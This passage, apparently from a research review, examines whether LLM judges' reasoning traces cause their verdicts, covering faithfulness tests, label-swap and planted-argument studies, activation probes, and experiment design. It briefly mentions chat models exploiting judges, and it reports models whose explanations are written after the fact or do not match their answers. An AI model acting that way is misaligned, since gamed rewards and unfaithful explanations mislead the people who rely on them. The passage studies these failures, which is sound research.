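Yu and colleagues also removed the answer from each trace and asked GPT-4o-mini to work it out, once with the question and once without. They call the reasoning sufficient if both attempts give the same answer. Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 puzzles. This test would probably be too easy for judges. If a judge keeps calling response B clearer in its trace, another model can guess the verdict whether the trace produced it or only justified it.

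Causal importance rose sharply when the model was trained on example traces before reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues tested this on eight puzzles where both measures had been close to zero, using reasoning written by o3-mini with the answers left out. With 64 or 512 examples, causal importance ended at around 0.4, compared with 0.05 without them, and accuracy was also higher. RRM's base models and most versions of RM-R1 had been trained on other models' traces, so they may depend on their own traces more than Qwen2.5-3B did. The gold-judge study is consistent with this, since judges trained on the gold judge's traces were harder for chat models to exploit.

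In another experiment, Yu and colleagues added causal importance to the reward. The models came to depend more on their traces, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Rechecking can therefore help only if the model depends on its trace, but that dependence doesn't guarantee any improvement. All these results come from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, none of which was a judge. They show that rewarding the outcome can leave the trace with little influence, but not how often this happens in judges.

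### Changing the text or the labels

Cutting a trace doesn't show whether the verdict would follow different content. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested this by starting each model's trace with a plausible but flawed argument for a different answer. They ran 12 open reasoning models on problems from seven tasks. To count as faithful, a model had to give an answer that agreed with its reasoning, unless it explained the change. The planted argument also had to change either the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its answer.

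The models failed on 49.7% of outputs, mostly because their reasoning and answers didn't match. The failures were concentrated in maths and code. They were less common in legal questions and in deciding whether to accept a scientific paper, the task closest to judging.

Some failures may be signs of good checking. A model that spots the planted mistake and returns to its original answer counts as unfaithful, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed, but a self-checking judge should do the same. Such corrections could contribute to the high failure rates in maths and code, where a model can redo the calculation. If applied to judges, the test would need to separate those that catch the planted mistake from those that ignore it.

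In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) changed labels instead of traces. Their causal framework for rationalisation treats labels as cues that should have no effect when the texts stay the same. In most of their experiments, five judges, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared two paraphrases of the same content. One label attributed a summary to a language model and the other to an older summarising program. The judges were shown no labels, true labels, swapped labels, meaningless badges, or swapped labels followed by the true ones.

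The prompt also varied. One version asked for a direct verdict with a short explanation, and another told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. A third, "proof before preference", required the judge to write notes with quotations before scoring and to base its scores and verdict only on those notes.

After swapped labels were corrected, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts under the direct and criteria prompts, and 5% to 22% under proof before preference. Padding a summary or making it sound more confident shifted verdicts towards it by 4 to 14 percentage points under the direct and criteria prompts, but by at most 2 points under proof before preference. The shifts were larger with the criteria prompt than with the direct one, so telling a judge what to consider isn't enough to stop style from affecting its verdicts.

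As printed, the first two prompts ask for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation cannot affect the verdict. These results are therefore more about justifications written afterwards than about reasoning traces. The proof before preference prompt asks for notes first, and its lower sensitivity to labels suggests that those notes can help determine the verdict. But when judges saw no labels, they also declared ties on 82% to 94% of near-identical pairs under this prompt, compared with almost none under the direct prompt. Ties are sensible for such pairs, but they leave few preferences for a label to change.

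Tapwal and colleagues also report that labels changed the explanations considerably even when the verdict stayed the same. The average distance between explanations was 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. For their formula to give distances that large, the two explanations' embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) would have to point in largely opposite directions. This is implausible for two texts about the same summaries, so the figure may measure something else. They report no confidence intervals.

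### Looking inside before the verdict

If the verdict exists before the written reasoning, researchers might be able to find it in the judge's activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied 64 open-weight evaluators, including some scalar reward models. Without changing the evaluators, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these activations which response people had preferred.

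The largest gap between verdicts and probes was on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the more polished response is usually the wrong one. The verdicts of 50 judges were right 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders of the responses, while probes on the same judges were right 84.6% of the time.

Much of that gap comes from length. Choosing the shorter response is right 79.9% of the time on this test, and the probes could learn to do this from the labels. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes' accuracy fell to 68.6%, still well above the 50.7% scored by probes trained on shuffled labels. On pairs balanced for length, a probe scored 68.4% and the verdicts scored 48.2%. This is good evidence that the activations hold information about preference that the verdicts don't reflect.

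Being able to read a preference from a judge's activations isn't evidence that the judge used that information. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that a probe can read a preference from the activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge relies on the information the probe found. They demonstrate the first two. For the second, they copied in activations from a run with the responses swapped. The verdict typically began to change when they did this at layers about 58% of the way through the network, earlier than the layers where they could read the verdict directly from the activations.

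That result concerns the order of layers within the computation of one token, not the order of sentences in a trace, so it doesn't show that a judge decides before it writes. The verdicts also came from the probabilities of the verdict tokens, apparently without the judge writing a trace first. An appendix table gives a figure of about 80% for judges committing to a verdict before their chain of thought, but the paper doesn't explain how it was measured, so it deserves little weight.

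To test whether the trace produces the verdict, a probe would have to predict the judge's own later verdict, rather than the human label, before the trace begins. Even a very accurate prediction would be ambiguous, because on an easy pair a first impression and a careful trace will usually lead to the same response. The probe could then predict the verdict even if the judge needed the trace to be sure.

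A trace might be needed for questions like those in JudgeBench. The verdicts there were right 54.5% of the time and the best probes 54.8%, so the right answer apparently wasn't available in a form the probes could detect. Many of these questions require calculation or several steps of reasoning, and Wu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge did better on this benchmark when it wrote a trace. On LLMBar, by contrast, a trace might only have to bring out information the judge already represents. This explanation is tentative, because a simple probe trained on a few hundred pairs can easily miss information that a network stores in a more complex form.

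### Letting a scalar model read the trace

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence that traces contain useful information. It introduces LatentRM, a system with two parts, both built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A generator reads the prompt and all the responses, writes a rubric, evaluates each response and gives it a score. A scalar model then reads the prompt, the responses and this trace, and produces its own scores, which decide the ranking.

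Lee and colleagues want to make the human ranking y as probable as possible given the prompt and responses x. They treat the trace z as a hidden step between them and maximise a lower bound on that probability:

log p(y | x) ≥ E_z[log p(y | x, z)]

The generator's reward is the log probability that the scalar model assigns to the correct ranking given the trace. If that probability is 60% with one trace and 90% with another, the rewards are −0.51 and −0.11. A reward based only on the verdict would be the same for both. If the traces did not affect the scalar model's scores, all traces for the same prompt would get the same reward and the generator would learn nothing from them. The procedure therefore encourages traces that affect the scores.

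Lee and colleagues withheld the correct ranking from the generator while it wrote, because it might otherwise invent a justification for any label. The teacher models that wrote RM-R1's training traces, however, were given the response they had to defend.

The table compares LatentRM with three alternatives trained on the same data. The multitask judge has the same two parts as LatentRM, but its generator is rewarded based on how its own written scores rank the responses. All figures are percentages, and the PPE figures cover only the questions with checkable answers.

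| Judge | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, no trace | 75.7 | 61.6 | 65.8 |
| Generative, written scores | 81.3 | 75.9 | 64.0 |
| Multitask | 81.7 | 80.1 | 71.9 |
| LatentRM | 82.8 | 81.3 | 72.1 |

LatentRM beats the scalar model by 7.1 points on RM-Bench and 6.3 on PPE, with its largest lead on pairs where style is misleading. This lead can't be attributed to the trace alone, because LatentRM also receives all the responses together, while the scalar model receives one at a time, and LatentRM uses a second model and far more computation. On PPE's instruction-following prompts, the scalar model leads, 64.1% to 55.4%.

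The multitask judge is a closer comparison because it receives the same responses and also passes a trace to a scalar model. Training the generator to write different traces added 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 0.2 on PPE. Lee and colleagues trained each system only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

In both the probe study and the two-part systems, a model trained to predict preferences does better than the judge's own stated verdict or scores. The probes read activations, while the scalar models read text, including the trace. LatentRM's scalar part often ranked the best response above the worst even when the generator's written scores ranked them the other way. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the scalar part uses the reasoning instead of copying the scores. That is plausible, but the scalar part also reads the prompt and responses, so it could have corrected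 the scores without using the reasoning.

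## Experiments that would separate the causes

LatentRM and the scalar model it beat differ in several ways at once, as do most of the judges in this debate. An experiment that separates the causes must specify which difference it measures. Statisticians do this with potential outcomes, which are the results the same case would have under each of several treatments.

### Four effects to estimate

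Let Y(t, w, f) be 1 if a judge's verdict on a labelled pair would match the label and 0 otherwise. Here t is 1 if the judge learned to write traces before its verdicts and 0 if it learned from verdicts alone. The variable w is what the judge writes before its verdict: nothing, a plain trace without rechecking, or a full trace with rechecking. The format, f, is whether the judge sees both responses together or one at a time. E is the average over all pairs.

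Trace effect = E[Y(1, full, f) − Y(1, nothing, f)]

This is what a judge trained to reason gains by writing its trace instead of answering at once.

Training effect = E[Y(1, nothing, f) − Y(0, nothing, f)]

This is how much learning to reason improves the verdicts a judge gives without reasoning.

Reflection effect = E[Y(1, full, f) − Y(1, plain, f)]

This compares two traces of equal length, one with rechecking and one without.

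Format effect = E[Y(1, w, both) − Y(1, w, single)]

This is what the judge gains from reading both responses together, with its training and the kind of trace unchanged.

The same judge can evaluate the same pair under every value of w and f, so one set of weights is enough to measure the trace, reflection and format effects, though random sampling adds some noise to the measurements. Measuring the training effect requires a second copy of the base model.

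Published comparisons usually estimate one of these effects or a sum of them. Comparing RRM with DirectJudge gives the trace effect plus the training effect, so RRM-32B's lead of 0.8 points on RewardBench could combine a trace effect of 3 points with a training effect of −2.2. The gold-judge comparison by Liu and colleagues gives the same sum plus the effect of a difference in training method. Zhang and colleagues isolated the trace effect by switching thinking on and off, but in models not trained to judge. J1 trained a separate judge for each format, so the gap between them mixes the format effect with whatever each judge learned in training. Adding up effects from different studies doesn't help, because the models and data differ.

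### Three copies of one base model

The experiment starts by training three copies of one base model on the same preference pairs. The direct copy learns to give only a verdict. The dual copy learns to judge each pair both immediately and after writing a reasoning trace, and a word in the prompt selects which it does. The verdict-first copy learns to give its verdict and then write the trace.

The verdict-first copy tests whether the teacher's explanations improve judgement. It is trained on the same explanations as the dual copy, but can't use a trace to reach its verdict. If it beats the direct copy, the explanations improved its judgement. If the dual copy's immediate verdicts are better still, learning to reason before the verdict improved judgement further.

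Kou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning rarely gets a model to write "wait" if it didn't already. A judge trained from an ordinary chat model by reinforcement learning alone might therefore write traces with little visible reflection to test, so a teacher is hard to avoid.

All three copies go through a supervised stage and then reinforcement learning with the same reward. If a judge gives the right letter 90% of the time, eight sampled verdicts all agree on 43% of pairs, and those pairs provide no training signal. The experimenters need to adjust for this, and for immediate verdicts they can calculate the expected reward exactly from the probabilities of the two letters instead of sampling verdicts.

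The experiments also shouldn't fix the number of passes through the data in advance. Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judges did best after one or two passes, while their reasoning judges did best after two or three in the supervised stage, so any fixed number would favour one kind. Instead, each copy should get the same budget for tuning on a separate validation set.

The dual copy practises answering immediately because switching off thinking doesn't reliably stop a model without that practice from reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including three Qwen3 models and GPT-5.4. With thinking off, 5.2% of answers to yes-or-no questions still contained visible reasoning, as did 45.6% of multiple-choice answers and 99.7% of open-ended ones. A strict instruction to answer without reasoning cut the multiple-choice figure to 5.4%.

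Forcing the answer creates a different problem, because it can lower accuracy. When Lei and colleagues made four of the models start with "The answer is", multiple-choice accuracy fell from 77.7% to 59.9%, and even accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell by 9 points. Some of the loss comes from scoring only the first answer, even if the model corrected it later. A badly designed no-trace arm can therefore understate the trace's effect if the judge still reasons, or overstate it if the forced opening disrupts the judge's answer.

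Commercial models also make these experiments harder, so open-weight models are a safer choice. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that the lowest setting of one Gemini model still allows a little reasoning, and that providers' light reasoning settings differ widely in how many tokens they use.

Whichever model they use, the experimenters should keep every output and compare the arms as assigned. If they drop the pairs on which the judge ignored the instruction, they may remove more easy pairs from one arm than from the other.

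### Rechecking, padding or stopping

To measure reflection, the experimenters have the dual copy write its trace until it reaches a provisional verdict, then save that text and continue it in three ways.

- **Free:** the judge goes on as it normally would.
- **Stopped:** a fixed phrase ends the trace, and the judge gives its verdict.
- **Padded:** the judge writes about as many tokens as in the free continuation, but only restates or elaborates on what it has already written.

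Subtracting the padded continuation's result from the free continuation's result gives the effect of reflection, and subtracting the stopped result from the padded result gives the effect of length. All three continuations start from the same text, so a better first verdict can't explain a difference between them. If the judge normally stops at its provisional verdict on a pair, that pair counts as zero in the average.

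It also helps to report how often the judge rechecked. If rechecking adds 5 points on the 30% of pairs where the judge does it, the reflection effect over all pairs is 1.5 points. Similarly, Han and colleagues score a planted argument only when it contradicts the model's original position, and they report how often that happens.

Some evidence suggests that padding alone makes little difference. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares longer and shorter traces that follow the same reasoning plan. Elaborating and restating never distinguished the cases where the longer trace won from those where it lost. In *JudgeLRM* (2025), a judge trained with a bonus for traces longer than 120 tokens did about 3% worse. The threshold is low, but the result gives no reason to expect length alone to help a judge.

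Padding could still fail as a control. Repeating an argument might make the judge less likely to change its provisional verdict, which would make free reflection look better than it is. The judge might also detect a mistake while restating a step. People should therefore read a sample of the padded traces instead of relying on a language model's labels.

The continuations also leave out checks before the provisional verdict, since those are in the shared text. Measuring their effect would require branching the trace at each earlier check, which would take far more compute.

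#### Why not ban the words or steer the model?

Banning reflection words does not reliably stop models from rechecking their work. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, banned more than 30 words in two models distilled from R1, one of them RRM-7B's base model. One trace still included "There must be a mistake in my understanding", and the model then reread the problem. Prompting a model to avoid such words could even make "wait" more frequent. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found that other words could start a reflection when "wait" was suppressed.

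Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng also ran two controls that any experiment banning words in a judge would need: banning random words, and banning words about as common as the reflection words. These are the larger model's scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks.

| Banned words | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.7% |
| Reflection words | 66.0% |
| Equally common words | 64.9% |
| Random words | 61.5% |

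Banning words unrelated to reflection moved accuracy by one or two points, so a change of that size after banning "wait" is weak evidence about reflection. The traces were also limited to 4,096 tokens, so a ban might help just because shorter traces are more likely to finish.

Blocking a list of words can also block longer words that contain them. "Against" contains "again", for example, and a judge may well need it. Wang and colleagues blocked every item in the model's vocabulary that contained one of their words, except for unreasonable matches, which they took off the list by hand.

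Steering the model's activations has a different side effect, which is that it also shortens the steps that aren't reflective. In *ReflCtrl* (2025), steering cut the tokens in reflective steps by 75% to 85% and the other tokens by 34% to 44%. If reflection takes up 360 tokens of a 1,000-token trace, cuts in the middle of those ranges would leave about 460 tokens, and nearly half of the lost tokens would come from non-reflective steps. A drop in accuracy could come from losing either reflection or other reasoning, so the padded continuation has to match the free one in length.

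### One response or two

Every continuation runs in both formats. The dual copy trains on both, so both are familiar at test time. It judges each pair in both orders in the pairwise format and scores the two responses in separate traces in the pointwise format, so each format uses two traces per pair. A pairwise verdict that flips when the order changes gets half credit, as does a pointwise tie.

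Pointwise scoring can produce ties that hide the judge's preferences, so it can fail for reasons unrelated to whether the judge sees both responses. A reward like J1's, which doesn't push scores to the ends of the scale, should limit ties. Averaging several scores per response would also help, but the pairwise judge would need as many votes to keep the comparison fair.

A third format separates seeing both responses from comparing them in writing. The judge sees both but must assess each one separately before naming a winner, as in the control version of PREPAIR. The difference in accuracy between this format and the free pairwise one gives the effect of written comparison, and the difference from the pointwise one gives the effect of seeing both responses. The control is imperfect because the response the judge reads first may influence its assessment of the other without the judge mentioning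 it.

Running every continuation in every format can also show whether rechecking works better when a judge sees both responses. If it does, the reflection effect should be larger in the pairwise format than in the pointwise format.

### Matching the computation with votes

A voting arm uses the trace's computation for many shorter judgements instead. The number of votes depends on whether the experimenters count only output tokens or input tokens as well. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a verifier used about 44,800 output and 71,600 input tokens per problem, while a single attempt at solving the problem used about 5,300 output and 800 input tokens. The verifier's tokens were therefore enough for 8 attempts counting output alone, or 19 counting both.

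For judges, the difference can be much larger and in the opposite direction. Suppose the prompt and responses take 1,500 tokens, a trace takes 2,000, and an immediate verdict takes 5. Matching output tokens allows 400 immediate verdicts per trace, but matching all tokens allows only two. If the system can store the processed prompt and reuse it, the number of verdicts that take as much compute as one trace is between these two figures. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) considers both arithmetic operations and waiting time when it compares verifiers at equal budgets, which is better than using token counts alone.

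Taking the majority of four hundred immediate verdicts would hardly be a fair test, because they all come from the same two probabilities and the majority will nearly always be the more probable letter. The votes should come from short explanations, which can raise different points about the responses. Think-RM ran a similar test, comparing one long trace with 16 short explanations, but it used separately trained judges.

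An experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) is a useful template. It had a model answer repeatedly without thinking until the answers' combined length matched the average length of its chain of thought. On tasks that require carrying out many steps in sequence, a majority vote over these answers helped only slightly and did far worse than chain of thought.

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) tests a task closer to judging, which is finding the first mistake in a maths solution. The evaluators either checked the whole solution eight times and voted, or checked each step separately, which took 7.6 calls on average. The table gives F1 scores.

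| Evaluator | One check | Eight votes | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 |

Examining each step beat repeating the whole check with a similar number of calls, although the lead was under a point for one of the larger models. Matching the number of calls only roughly matches compute, because calls can use different numbers of tokens.

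The better method can depend on the compute budget. In *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025), a generative verifier looked better than a majority vote when both had the same number of candidate solutions. When the computation used for verification was included, the verifier needed 8 times as much computation to match the vote and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%. A voting arm should therefore run at several compute budgets, including some well below what a full trace requires.

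### Filler text

Replacing the judge's reasoning with filler would test whether extra tokens help regardless of what they contain. The judge reads the prompt and responses, then a row of dots or numbers, and gives its verdict. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) used this control, with rows of dots up to the length of the longest chain of thought. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from filler on common tests, though small models could learn to use it on certain tasks.

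That has changed for some larger models. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations and from 54% to 72% on sums that required recalling a fact. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, rose from 31% to 46% on the equations with its reasoning suppressed. But a Qwen3 model with 480 billion parameters gained only 4 points on a letter puzzle and nothing on addition.

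The kind, position and length of filler matter too. Brauer and colleagues found that scrambled sequences helped less than ordered ones, that filler had to come after the question, and that very long filler began to hurt. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) tested six kinds of filler on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose by up to 12 points in some cases, but more than 64 padding tokens severely harmed all but one of the models. An experiment with judges should try several kinds and lengths and choose the best on validation pairs, because choosing it on the test pairs would exaggerate its benefit.

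If filler doesn't help, the judge may not have learned to use it. Training another copy of the judge with filler before each verdict would make the test fairer. Even then, filler would not fully replace the computation in a trace. When Brauer and colleagues looked inside DeepSeek V3, its hidden work on the equations resembled its usual single pass spread over more positions, rather than a written derivation in which each result feeds into the next step. A trace could therefore beat filler because of its step-by-step work, even if rechecking adds nothing.

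### Which arm removes which confound

| Confound | Arm or rule that removes it |
|---|---|
| Different base models | Every copy starts from the same weights |
| Different preference data | Every copy trains on the same pairs |
| Knowledge from the teacher's traces | The verdict-first copy |
| Different training methods | The same stages, reward and tuning budget |
| Unfamiliarity with answering at once | The dual copy, which practises both modes |
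| More computation per verdict | Votes over short explanations, at several budgets |
| More tokens before the verdict | Padded continuations and filler |
| More rechecking on hard pairs | Every pair goes through every arm |
| Written comparison mixed with seeing both responses | Both in view, with separate assessments |
| Position bias and ties | Both orders, with half credit for flips and ties |
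| The benchmark's mix of prompts | Separate results for each domain |
| Leaked test items | New prompts and responses |

### How many pairs it takes

Every pair goes through every arm, so the experimenters can compare two arms on each pair by subtracting one's correctness from the other's, which gives 1, 0 or −1. Let d be the share of pairs on which only one arm is right, and let δ be the average difference. The variance of the differences is d − δ², which is close to d when δ is small, so the standard error over n pairs is about √(d/n).

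For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level, δ has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Squaring 2.8 gives 7.84, so

n ≈ 7.84 × d / δ²

If one arm is right and the other wrong on 10% of pairs, detecting a two-point gain takes about 1,960 pairs, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 7,840. The table solves the same formula for the gain, showing the smallest one that each benchmark could reliably detect with one result per item.

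| Benchmark | Items | d = 10% | d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (GPT-4o pairs) | 350 | 4.7 points | 6.7 points |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human votes | 16,038 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| RMB | about 18,000 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

When the experiment measures the trace effect, the two arms may differ in correctness on more than 10% of pairs. The fast and slow modes of Wu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge differed in correctness on 307 of 700 JudgeBench judgements, or 44%. At that rate, an experiment with 350 pairs and one judgement each could reliably detect only a gain of about 10 points or more. Some of those differences come from sampling, so the experimenters should run one arm twice to measure how often its judgements change between runs. Averaging several traces per pair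 would reduce this noise.

For reflection, d is roughly the share of provisional verdicts that rechecking reverses, since a judge has only two possible verdicts. Detecting a one-point gain would take about 3,100 pairs if rechecking reverses 4% of verdicts, and 7,840 if it reverses 10%.

Experimenters should average the results from a pair's two orders and count the pair once, because the two results aren't independent. The nine comparisons that RM-Bench makes from each prompt aren't independent either. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, its 11,943 comparisons would be equivalent to about 2,400 independent ones (11,943 / (1 + 8 × 0.5)). RMB's pairs may overlap in a similar way, which would make its figures in the table too favourable.

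Detecting a one-point gain separately in chat, safety, maths and code would take about 31,000 pairs in total, if only one of the two conditions being compared is right on 10% of pairs. Testing whether the reflection effect differs between formats takes about twice as many pairs as measuring an effect of the same size in one format, because the noise from both comparisons adds up.

Before the experiment starts, the experimenters should also divide the pairs by difficulty, based on how often other models judge them correctly. The length of the judge's own traces is a poor substitute for this measure. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* reports a correlation of −0.25 between length and accuracy in ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B and attributes it to harder attempts producing longer traces.

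The experiment needs several training runs of each copy, because adding test pairs doesn't reduce the uncertainty from variation between runs. Kou and colleagues note that their confidence intervals for models from single runs cover only the randomness of evaluation. Suppose a judge's accuracy varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. With five runs of each copy, the difference between two copies has a standard error of 0.8 × √(2/5), or about 0.5 points. The smallest training effect the experiment could reliably detect would then be about 1.4 points, however many pairs it used. Estimates of the trace, reflection and format effects depend less on the number of runs, because each comparison uses a single set of weights.

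A large laboratory could train each of the three copies five times. Reinforcement learning for Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges took 20 to 40 hours on 32 GPUs. At that rate, the 15 runs would take roughly 10,000 to 19,000 GPU-hours, and probably less, since the direct copy writes no traces.

Getting suitable test pairs is harder. Only RMB and the votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations have enough pairs to detect a one-point gain with d at 10%, and both have been public since 2024, so a recent base model's training data may include their prompts. A convincing test would need several thousand new prompts, written after the base model's training data ends, with responses from models not used to train the judges. Programs could label the maths and code pairs. For ordinary conversation, several people would have to judge each pair, and their rate of disagreement would show how accurate any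 judge could be.
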